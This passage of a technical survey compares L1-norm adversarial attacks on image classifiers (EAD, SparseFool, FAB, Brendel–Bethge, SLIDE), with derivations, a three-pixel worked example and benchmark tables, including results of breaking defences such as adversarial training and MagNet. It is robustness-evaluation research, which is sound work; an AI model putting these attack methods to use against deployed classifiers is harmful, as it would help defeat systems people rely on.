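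Chen and colleagues use two rules to choose the final image. The elastic-net rule picks the successful image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁. At their usual setting, β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is almost an L2 rule. On MNIST, the L1 term contributes about 0.02 to the sum and the squared L2 norm about 4, so the L1 rule finds images with a noticeably smaller total change in the same run.

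### A threshold that leaves out the step size

The textbook version of this algorithm uses τ = α_k·β. A gradient step of size α_k minimizes a linear model of g plus 1/(2α_k) times the squared distance moved. Adding β|d| to this objective and multiplying by α_k gives the sum in the previous derivation, with α_k·β in place of τ.

Chen and colleagues set τ = β. The proof in their supplement defines the shrinkage step without a step size but applies it after a gradient step of size α_k. The proof therefore holds only if α_k = 1, but they start with α_k = 0.01.

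The published step is a valid shrinkage step for a different objective. A partly changed pixel stays where it is when the gradient step and the shrinkage cancel, which happens when the slope of g has size β/α_k. Under the stated objective, the slope would have size β. The actual weight on the L1 norm is therefore β/α_k, which is 100β at the start of a run and grows as the step size shrinks. If the step size falls as α₀/√k, the weight is about 3,200β by the thousandth iteration.

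At β = 0.001, an unchanged pixel starts to move only if c times the slope of h is greater than 0.1. With the textbook threshold, that product would only have to exceed 0.001. The attack can partly compensate by raising c. But a user who reads β as the weight in the printed objective will underestimate the L1 penalty by a factor of at least 100.

### Why the tanh substitution does poorly

Chen and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution on the elastic-net objective, optimizing w with Adam, and found that changing β made little difference. The figures below are mean L1 norms for random targets. The shrinkage results use the elastic-net rule.

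| β | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, shrinkage | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.00001 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| 0.0001 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.001 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

Chen and colleagues blame the kink in the L1 norm, because gradient methods converge slowly across such kinks. They got similar results with three other optimizers. Substituting ½(tanh(w) + 1) for each pixel value also rules out soft thresholding, because the penalty is no longer a simple absolute value in terms of w. The substitution also can't restore a black pixel exactly, because the expression approaches 0 only as w goes to minus infinity.

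The missing step size probably also explains much of the gap. The tanh version minimizes the printed objective, so its L1 weight is β. At β = 0.01 on MNIST, the L1 term is only 0.22, compared with 4.1 for the squared L2 norm, so even an exact solution would probably have almost the same L1 norm as without the penalty. The shrinkage version gives the L1 norm a weight of at least 1 at the same nominal β. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images are smaller and the two terms are closer in size, at 0.12 and 0.17, and the tanh version's L1 norm falls from 13.6 to 11.5. The experiment therefore compares two penalty weights as well as two solvers, and it does not show how tanh would perform with the weight that EAD uses.

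Raising β too far increases the L1 norm. Under the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, the mean L1 norm falls to 5.2 at β = 0.005 but rises again to 6.6 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking. Once the attack succeeds on an image, the gradient of h is zero, and the next shrinkage step reduces every change by another 0.05, which is too coarse for searching near the boundary.

### The three-pixel example

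Solving the elastic-net objective exactly shows what the L1 penalty can and cannot do. The table assumes c is large enough for the attack to succeed.

| β | Perturbation | L1 norm | L2 norm | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.866, 0.721) | 1.787 | 1.144 | 0.58 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.907, 0.672) | 1.779 | 1.146 | 0.94 |
| 3.28 | (0.2, 1, 0.56) | 1.760 | 1.163 | 1.76 |

As β rises, the change moves from pixel 3 to pixel 2, which has the larger weight. At β = 3.28, pixel 2 reaches its limit and the perturbation has the smallest possible L1 norm. Any larger β gives the same perturbation, provided c rises too. With the published threshold and a step size of 0.01, a nominal β of 0.01 corresponds to the row for β = 1.

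The total change falls, but all three pixels still change. The penalty depends only on how much each pixel changes, so a heavier penalty favours changing pixel 1, which has the largest weight, even though the best two-pixel attack leaves pixel 1 unchanged.

Pixels with small weights do drop out of the perturbation. If the image had a fourth pixel with a weight of 0.5 and plenty of room, the attack would change it by 0.14 at β = 0 and not at all at β = 1. Soft thresholding makes perturbations sparser in this way on real images, where most pixels have little effect on the margin.

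### Results in 2017

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 ImageNet images with nine targets each. The table gives averages for random targets with β = 0.001, where every attack succeeded. The peak change is the largest change to any single colour value.

| | L1 norm | L2 norm | Peak change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 attack | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 130 |
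| MNIST, EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 76 |
| MNIST, EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 1,210 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 266 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 | 98 |
| ImageNet, L2 attack | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet, EAD, elastic-net rule | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 | 1,980 |
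| ImageNet, EAD, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 | 655 |

On ImageNet, the L1 rule cut the total change by 82%, but more than doubled the L2 norm and made the peak change about ten times as large. The older L1 attack in the comparison, which takes ten gradient steps of a fixed L1 size, did much worse, succeeding on 77% of the ImageNet attempts with a mean L1 norm of 526.

The tables in *EAD* contain no pixel counts, so the last column here estimates sparsity with the effective support, a measure from *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026). The effective support is the square of the L1 norm divided by the square of the L2 norm. It equals n if n colour values all change by the same amount and is less than n if the changes are unequal, so it never exceeds the number of changed values. The estimates are only rough because they come from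 averages over many images.

EAD is still far sparser than the L2 attack, but it is not a few-pixel attack. On CIFAR-10, the 98 colour values it changes cover at least 33 pixels, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack made an average of 13 changes against a random target. On MNIST, the figures are about 41 for EAD and 16 for the L0 attack.

A small L1 norm does not guarantee sparsity in newer attacks either. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each colour value in three of them, while still limiting the total change. Over 18 combinations of attack, network and image dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less, and the median effective support nearly tripled. The attacks could usually spread the same total change over more of the image and still succeed.

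### Transfer to other networks

Chen and colleagues emphasized transfer, where an attacker builds an image on one network and uses it against another. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network and tested the images on a defensively distilled one. With κ = 0, few images from any method transferred, because an image that barely fools one network often fails on another. Raising κ makes the attack find images that the first network misclassifies with more confidence. EAD's success rate reached 98.6% at κ = 50, while the L2 attack's best was 87.4%, at κ = 40. For the hardest target label, EAD's best rate was 87% and the L2 attack's was 30.5%.

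Their explanation is that shrinkage removes changes to unimportant pixels and leaves a more robust perturbation. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between the attacks, such as the solver.

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) repeated the comparison on a better-defended network. Madry and colleagues had trained this MNIST network on attacked images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and had invited others to attack it under the same limit. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit and generated their images using three undefended networks at once. They chose target classes at random and set β to 0.01, the largest value they tried and the most successful.

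| κ | L2 attack, success | EAD, success | L2 attack, L2 norm | EAD, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 27.4% | 2.48 | 3.21 |
| 30 | 69.4% | 85.8% | 4.86 | 5.18 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 98.5% | 8.04 | 7.71 |
| 70 | 34.8% | 67.2% | 10.88 | 10.36 |

EAD did better at every κ. The comparison is clearest at κ = 50, where EAD also had the smaller L1 and L2 norms. At κ = 10 it succeeded far more often, but its successful images had a larger L2 norm. None of these perturbations is very sparse or subtle. At κ = 50, the mean L1 norm was 93, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.12, and the peak change was 1, the full range from black to white.

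A peak change of 1 is far outside the limit of 0.3, so these results do not contradict what Madry and colleagues claimed for their network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that their own attacks on this kind of training sometimes succeeded but did not invalidate its claims. They cited Sharma and Chen as evidence that training against one kind of limit gives only partial protection against others. Raising the limit during training did not help, because when Sharma and Chen retrained the network with limits of 0.4 or more, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to about 11%, roughly the level of guessing.

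The other follow-up tested MagNet, a defence that rejects images unlike its training data. It passes the rest through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, before classifying them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, built untargeted attacks on the undefended classifier, as an attacker unaware of MagNet would. On MNIST, about 90% of EAD's images got past the defence, compared with 10% for the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 80% and 52%.

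Giving MagNet two extra detectors and a larger autoencoder cut EAD's best success rate to 66% on MNIST, but using a larger autoencoder on CIFAR-10 raised it to 94%.

Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the strong results its inventors had reported, so these figures may come from attacks on a weaker defence. Some of their L1 norms for MNIST must also be wrong, because they are smaller than the L2 norms in the same rows, and a perturbation's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet in 2017 with an L2 attack, but their attacker knew that the defence used an autoencoder.

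Chen and colleagues also trained a network on EAD's images, which made it only modestly harder to attack. They added 9,000 of these images to the MNIST training set and attacked the retrained network. EAD still succeeded every time, but the mean L1 norm of its changes under the L1 rule rose from 14.1 to 17.0. When they added images from both EAD and the L2 attack, the mean was 16.8.

### How the attack ranks now

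Chen worked on both follow-ups and Sharma on one, so the best independent evidence comes from later benchmarks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran every attack untargeted, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It built an ideal attack from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, then scored each real attack by how closely it matched the ideal across all perturbation sizes. A perfect match scores 100%.

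| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best L1 attack | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| EAD, Foolbox library | 70% | 90.7% |
| EAD, ART library | 53.3% | not among the top five |

The Foolbox version of EAD came fifth among the L1 attacks on both collections. On ImageNet it averaged 403 forward and 206 backward passes and took 78 seconds, compared with 1,086 seconds for the top attack and 339 for the runner-up. Its results varied between CIFAR-10 networks, from 86% on one adversarially trained network to 48% on another.

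The ART version of EAD was among the worst L1 attacks on CIFAR-10. It made about five backward passes for every forward pass, used its whole budget, and failed on 15% of images, while the Foolbox version succeeded on all of them. A weak result for EAD may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the method.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine minimum-norm attacks into sets and keep the smallest perturbation that any attack in the set finds for each image. An attack that is mediocre on average can still help if it does well on images where the others do badly. They compared their L1 sets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 defended networks. Their sets did at least as well on 8 of the networks with 4,000 passes per image, and on all 13 with 12,000.

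## Treating the decision boundary as flat: SparseFool and other boundary methods

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks must search for the constant c, which weighs the classifier's loss against the size of the change. Boundary methods avoid this search by using the decision boundary, the set of images where the true label's score equals the highest score of any other label and the margin is zero. They approximate this curved surface near a given image with a flat plane, because the smallest change that reaches a plane has an exact formula. If the label is still the same after that change, the attack computes a new plane and repeats.

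### DeepFool and its L1 version

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack of this kind for the L2 norm. At the current image, the attack computes two things for each wrong label k. One is the gap g_k = f_y − f_k, which shows how far the label trails the true one. The other is the list of weights w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y, the rates at which raising each colour value would close the gap. If the logits were linear, the L2 distance to the tie would be g_k/‖w_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the label with the smallest distance and takes the step

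r = (g_k/‖w_k‖₂²)·w_k

In the linear model, this step lands exactly on the boundary. With two labels, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The procedure can stop on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. The attack took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, using a graphics card of the time.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a step for other Lp norms, which changes each colour value in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1), where q = p/(p − 1). As p approaches 1, q grows without limit, and the change to the colour value with the largest weight becomes far larger than the rest. L1 DeepFool therefore changes only that colour value at each step, by g_k/|w_i|, so 20 steps can change at most 20 colour values.

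L1 DeepFool's step ignores the box constraint, which keeps colour values within the valid range. Modas and colleagues found that clipping the values to that range reduced the attack's success on VGG-16 from almost 100% to 13%. The attack had changed an average of only about 19 pixels in each 224-by-224 image, so the individual changes were large. Clipping weakens an L2 attack much less because the attack changes most colour values only slightly, so few of them leave the valid range.

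Clipping after every step did not help either, and the three-pixel example suggests why. After the first step, pixel 1 is at its limit and the margin is still 4.4. Pixel 1 still has the largest weight, so the attack keeps choosing it and clipping the change to zero.

### How SparseFool fills pixels

SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues designed to fix this, keeps a list of colour values that it has already used. It also takes its plane from a point on the boundary instead of from the current image:

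1. Run L2 DeepFool from the current image to find a nearby point x_B just across the boundary.
2. Compute the weights w = ∇f_t − ∇f_y at x_B, where t is the new label. This vector is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Treat the boundary as the plane through x_B with this normal.
4. Take the unused colour value with the largest weight, change it by the amount that would reach the plane on its own, and clip the result to the valid range.
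5. Mark that value as used. If the image has not reached the plane, return to step 4.
6. If the classifier still gives the true label, clear the list and return to step 1 from the new image.

In the three-pixel example, L2 DeepFool proposes the change (0.67, 0.50, 0.42). This takes pixel 1 beyond its limit, but the result isn't affected because a linear margin gives the same plane wherever it is computed. SparseFool then changes pixels 1, 2 and 3 in turn and returns (0.2, 1, 0.56). This solution has the smallest L1 norm, but it changes three pixels when two would be enough. The rule ranks pixels by weight alone, so it uses pixel 1 first even though that pixel can contribute little.

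Modas and colleagues found that the attack converged better if it aimed beyond the boundary. They replaced x_B in step 3 with x_i + λ(x_B − x_i), where x_i is the current image and λ, SparseFool's only parameter, is at least 1. In tests on 4,000 ImageNet images, λ values near 1 gave the sparsest perturbations, but the attack fooled the network less often and took more rounds. With larger values, the attack could succeed in a single round but changed more pixels.

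With a linear margin, λ multiplies the drop that the attack aims for. Setting λ = 1.1 in the example raises the target from 5.2 to 5.72 and the change in pixel 3 from 0.56 to 0.77, and neither increase is necessary. Modas and colleagues used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries had been flat, setting λ = 3 would only have made the attack change more pixels than necessary.

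### How flat the boundary is

Modas and colleagues justify using a plane by citing earlier studies, which found that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near real images. Mean curvature averages the bending over all directions along the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are thousands of these directions, so the average could be low even if the boundary bends sharply in a few of them. Bends toward the image also cancel bends away from it in the average.

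A sparse attack also moves the image much further, in L2 distance, than the L2 attack used to find the plane. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image have the same weight, the shortest L2 step changes them all equally. Making the same total change with only 30 of them takes a step about ten times as long. A plane that fits the boundary well at x_B may fit it poorly that far away.

Modas and colleagues expected one round to be enough, but in many cases the classifier's label didn't change. They attribute this to the boundary being only locally flat, which means the sparse step can land where the real boundary has curved away from the plane. Starting a new round from that image gives the attack a new boundary point and a new normal. This usually gets the image across the boundary eventually, but it doesn't undo changes to pixels selected using an earlier, less accurate plane, because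 each round looks for the smallest change from the current image rather than the original.

Another experiment by Modas and colleagues suggests that large changes achieve less than the flat model predicts. They attacked 100 ImageNet images, limiting the change in each colour value to δ on the scale from 0 to 255. Raising δ above about 25 hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. If the boundary were flat, doubling the limit from 25 to 50 should roughly halve that number, because most of the pixels could then contribute twice as much. The result shows that perturbations can be made less visible with few extra changed pixels, as Modas and colleagues point out, but it also suggests that a pixel's effect levels off well before the pixel reaches black or white.

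Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, may make boundaries flatter. Modas (2022) tested SparseFool on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one in the doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. The attack's average time fell from 0.69 seconds on the first network to 0.3 on the second, which Modas attributes to the second network's very low curvature. The attack still succeeded every time, but the median share of changed pixels rose from 1.27% to 2.44%.

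That explanation does not hold for every adversarially trained network. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) compared the size of the perturbations found by L2 DeepFool with those found by their own, more careful attack. The figures are mean L2 norms over successful attacks.

| | L2 DeepFool | Croce and Hein's attack |
|---|---|---|
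| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained by Madry and colleagues | 4.95 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.73 |

On three of the networks, DeepFool's boundary point is at most about a third further away than it needs to be. On the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, it is more than four times as far away as it needs to be, so SparseFool would build its plane in the wrong place. SparseFool did fail on that network, which still classified 96.4% of the test images correctly when a total change of up to 12.5 was allowed. With the same limit, 100 runs per image of Croce and Hein's attack reduced this to 0.5%. Croce and Hein attribute such failures to gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead an attack even though successful perturbations exist.

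### SparseFool's results in 2019

When SparseFool appeared, its main advantage was speed. Modas and colleagues compared it with JSMA (the saliency-map attack) and the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients and raises its limit on changed pixels until it succeeds. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

| | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
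|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.3 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.7 s | 0.20%, 167 s |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.18%, 5.1 s | not run | not run |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.23%, 8.1 s | not run | not run |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.29%, 10.1 s | not run | not run |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.14%, 4.9 s | not run | not run |

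SparseFool succeeded on every image except 0.07% of the MNIST digits. Setting similar numbers of randomly chosen colour values to black or white fooled the ImageNet networks on only 10% to 18% of images. However, keeping pixel values within the valid range required more changes. On VGG-16, SparseFool's median of 0.18% is about five times the average of 0.037% for L1 DeepFool's invalid images.

The CIFAR-10 rows show SparseFool's main weakness. It took less than half a percent of the one-pixel attack's time but changed 11 to 13 pixels, while the one-pixel attack needed one or two. Modas and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on only 100 images, but the small sample can't explain so large a gap. SparseFool changes more pixels because it solves an L1 problem on a flat approximation of the boundary, and, as they acknowledge, the solution is often not the one with the fewest pixels. They accepted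 this to get an attack that could handle ImageNet.

SparseFool is also a weak L1 attack, even though it minimizes the L1 norm. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a total change of up to 4 allowed, Croce and Hein found that SparseFool left 58.6% of images correctly classified, while the elastic-net attack (EAD) left 24.1%. SparseFool can return the exact L1 answer when the margin is linear, but on a real network it aims past the boundary, adds up changes from several planes, and stops as soon as it succeeds, without trying to shrink the total change.

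The perturbations also transfer poorly to other networks. In tests on three ImageNet networks, between 8% and 28% of the images built to fool one network also fooled another.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein kept DeepFool's plane but changed what happens after each step, so that the attack keeps looking for smaller perturbations. Their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, has versions for several norms, including L1. At each iteration, it picks the wrong label whose plane is nearest and solves this problem twice:

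minimize ‖z − a‖₁ subject to z lying on the plane and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1

Here a is the current image x_i in one calculation and the original image x in the other. The solution fills colour values in order of weight, as SparseFool does. If no valid image lies on the plane, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to it. Calling the two resulting steps d and d₀, the next image is

x_{i+1} = clip( (1 − α)(x_i + ηd) + α(x + ηd₀) )

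The second term pulls the attack back towards the original image, which DeepFool and SparseFool never do. The value of α is ‖d‖₁/(‖d‖₁ + ‖d₀‖₁), capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is small when the current image is close to the boundary, because the plane is most accurate there and less reliable at the original. The factor η, usually 1.05, helps the attack cross the boundary.

When FAB finds a misclassified image, it records the image and moves 10% of the way back to the original. It continues from there, which keeps it near the boundary while it searches for a crossing closer to the original. A short final search along the line to the original removes any unnecessary perturbation that remains. FAB can also restart from random points near the original, no further away than half the size of the best perturbation so far.

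In the three-pixel example, both calculations give (0.2, 1, 0.56), the same L1 answer as SparseFool. On a real network, FAB improves on SparseFool's L1 norm, but nothing in its method would make it change fewer pixels. Moving back towards the original shrinks every change by the same proportion, so it does not restore any pixel completely. Averaging two images that each have few changed pixels can also produce an image with more changed pixels than either.

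The next table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly when the total change may not exceed the stated limit. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| | SparseFool | EAD | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, limit 8 | 60.3 | 26.6 | 31.3 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, limit 7.5 | 96.4 | 49.5 | 66.1 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
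| CIFAR-10, ordinary, limit 4 | 58.6 | 24.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, limit 8.75 | 44.7 | 19.2 | 25.7 | 22.5 | 20.2 |

Much of FAB's advantage over EAD comes from the adversarially trained MNIST network. Across all six networks that Croce and Hein tested on these two collections, 100 runs of FAB reduced average accuracy to 29.5%, compared with 35.8% for EAD. Without that network, the averages are 32.1% for FAB and 32.6% for EAD, and EAD was the strongest attack in 13 of the 25 remaining comparisons. EAD might have done better with other settings. Croce and Hein ran it with β = 0.05, and Chen and colleagues had found that this value gave larger L1 norms on CIFAR-10 than 0.005 did, though on a different network.

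Computation time depends on the number of runs. Each run has 100 iterations, and each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so ten runs take about 3,000 passes. On CIFAR-10, ten runs took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 3.4 for EAD and 12.1 for 100 runs of FAB.

FAB needs the gradients of all the logits to find the nearest plane, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For such cases, Croce and Hein suggest a version that targets one likely wrong label at a time and accepts any misclassification along the way.

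Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect FAB, because it doesn't move the plane. Attacks that follow the gradient of cross-entropy loss can stall on large logits, as earlier attacks did against defensive distillation. Croce and Hein tested both kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 network, limiting the largest single change rather than the total. A standard cross-entropy attack left the network's accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%.

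### Following the boundary from the other side

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and makes it gradually more like the original. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, used the nearest image in the collection with a different label, although random noise or the output of another attack will also do. A search along the line between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary. The attack then follows the boundary towards the original, on the theory that gradients are most reliable there. At each step, it chooses the move d from the current image x̃ that solves

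minimize ‖x − x̃ − d‖_p subject to b·d = c, 0 ≤ x̃ + d ≤ 1 and ‖d‖₂² ≤ r

The vector b is the gradient of the margin at x̃. The condition b·d = c keeps the new image on the flat approximation of the boundary, which requires c to equal minus the current margin. The paper omits the minus sign, which would double the margin instead of removing it, but Brendel's released code, in *BrendelBethge attacks* (2019), has the correct sign. The last condition sets a trust region, a limit on how far the attack may move before it recomputes the gradient.

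Setting p to 1 gives the L1 attack. The code solves its subproblem with a form of soft thresholding, as in EAD, so colour values can return exactly to their originals. With p set to 0, each step minimizes the number of changed colour values, which is hard for a real network's boundary but easy once the boundary is treated as a plane. The code starts this calculation from the original image and ranks each colour value by its weight multiplied by its room to change. It then goes down the ranking, changing each value as far as it can, until it reaches the plane.

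In the three-pixel example, the largest possible drops from pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 3 and 2.5, so the L0 version changes pixel 2 as far as allowed, then raises pixel 3 by 0.88. This gives the two-pixel solution that the L1 methods miss.

| | Where it computes the plane | Distance it minimizes | Three-pixel result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 DeepFool | current image | L1 from the current image, ignoring the box | (1.3, 0, 0), not valid |
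| SparseFool | nearby boundary point | L1 from the current image | (0.2, 1, 0.56) |
| FAB, L1 | current image | L1 from the current and original images | (0.2, 1, 0.56) |
| Brendel–Bethge, L0 | current image, near the boundary | changed values relative to the original | (0, 1, 0.88) |

A small trust region keeps the plane accurate but lets few values return to their originals in one step, because undoing a large change requires a large move. The L0 code's default radius does little to limit steps. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 3,072, although no two valid images are more than about 55 apart, so it has no effect until the code has halved it at least six times. The code halves it only occasionally, when progress stalls. Until the limit takes effect, each step rebuilds the whole perturbation using weights measured at the current image, and so relies on the flat model over the full distance. Averaging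 the normal over several steps may reduce the resulting errors. The published experiments tuned the radius, so they may have used shorter steps.

Brendel and colleagues tested the L0 and L1 versions on five defended networks and reported median changes relative to image size. The table converts their results for untargeted attacks into the number of colour values changed (L0) and the total change (L1).

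| | Brendel–Bethge, values changed | JSMA, values changed | Brendel–Bethge, L1 norm | EAD, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 56 | 179 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 49 | 116 | 5.5 | 18.4 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 6 | 65 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 7 | 107 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, logit pairing | 3 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

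The Brendel–Bethge attack did better in every row and succeeded on close to 100% of images. JSMA was already old and weak by then, so the L0 result is less impressive than it looks. A rough comparison with the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack is also favourable. When it had to produce a particular label on a distilled MNIST network, Brendel–Bethge changed a median of 8 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean of 19 on their own distilled network.

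The Brendel–Bethge attack's L1 results are close to FAB's. Both papers attacked the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, and FAB's mean L1 norm was 3.4 while the Brendel–Bethge median was 3.0. EAD's results differ more between the papers, with a mean of 8.3 in Croce and Hein's test and a median of 15.1 in Brendel and colleagues' test. Brendel and colleagues used β = 0.01 and Croce and Hein used 0.05, so the choice of penalty may account for part of the difference.

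The table shows each attack's best results, since Brendel and colleagues ran every attack five times per image and tried many settings for most of them. In their tests of the L2 and L∞ versions (L∞ measures the largest single change), using one setting and one run made the results about 15% to 19% worse. The L2 version needed 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final result, while the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack often needed several hundred. Solving the subproblem added little to the running time.

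SparseFool did extremely badly in the same experiments, with a median L0 score of 1 on all five networks, equivalent to changing every colour value. This is hard to reconcile with Modas's success on every image against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein's version of SparseFool also reduced such a network's accuracy from 79.4% to 20.2% with a total change of up to 20. Brendel and colleagues tried only one setting for SparseFool and as many as 96 for other attacks, so its score of 1 probably reflects the implementation or the setting more than the method.

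## Gradient steps within an L1 budget and the valid image range

Boundary methods search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack, designed to maximize the classifier's loss while keeping the size of the perturbation within a limit ε. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints.

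PGD is a standard attack when the limit applies to the L2 norm or to the largest single change. An L1 limit causes two problems. The best step changes only one colour value, and the usual shortcut for the projection leaves part of the budget unused.

### Why the steepest step changes one value

Let w be the gradient of the loss. A small step δ raises the loss by about Σ w_i·δ_i, so each unit of change in colour value i adds at most |w_i|. Under an L1 limit, where the changes may total at most ε, the best step changes only the value with the largest |w_i|, by the full ε. Under an L2 limit, the best step changes every value in proportion to w_i. Under an L∞ limit, which caps the largest single change at ε, the best step changes every value by the full ε.

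A step that changes only one colour value makes slow progress, because 100 such steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Like L1 DeepFool's step, it also does not account for the box constraint.

Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that when the image must also stay in its valid range, the best step takes each value to its limit, from the largest weight to the smallest, until the budget runs out. (The paper's statement of this result puts the smallest weights first, but its proof uses the correct order.) In the three-pixel example with a budget of 1.2, this step is (0.2, 1, 0).

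The valid range is therefore a reason to change several values at once. If an image's colour values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so a total change of ε requires changing roughly 2ε values. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7 values.

### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already spread the step over many values for the sake of speed. Their sparse L1 descent attack, SLIDE, repeats these steps:

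1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Ignore any colour value that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push further out.
3. Select the values with the largest gradients, usually the top 1%.
4. Change each selected value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the perturbation onto the L1 ball, the set of perturbations with a total change of at most ε, and clip the image to the valid range.

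On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 values. On undefended networks, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than PGD that changes one value per step. It also beat an earlier attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards the best point in the allowed set and so needs no projection. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the Frank–Wolfe attack did badly because its steps shrink too quickly, which gives the first few too much influence.

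SLIDE did about as well as the elastic-net attack (EAD), which takes more computation. With the total change limited to 7.84, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks still classified 66.6% of images correctly under either attack. A network trained against attacks that limit the largest single change classified 19.4% correctly under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD.

Both attacks depend on a useful gradient, and an MNIST network trained with Madry and colleagues' method does not provide one. It kept 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer, where the strongest filters compute ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)). A black background pixel has no effect on these filters until it rises above 0.3, so their gradient with respect to that pixel is zero. An L1 budget allows an attack to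 raise some pixels past 0.3, but the gradient does not show which ones to raise.

### Projecting onto the budget and the box together

SLIDE projects onto the L1 ball first, then clips. The result is always valid, but clipping leaves part of the allowed change unused. Suppose a gradient step in the three-pixel example produces the perturbation v = (0.8, 0.9, 0.7), and the budget is 1.2.

| | Perturbation | Total change | Drop in margin |
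|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the L1 ball | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | not valid |
| Project, then clip | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.0 | 3.05 |
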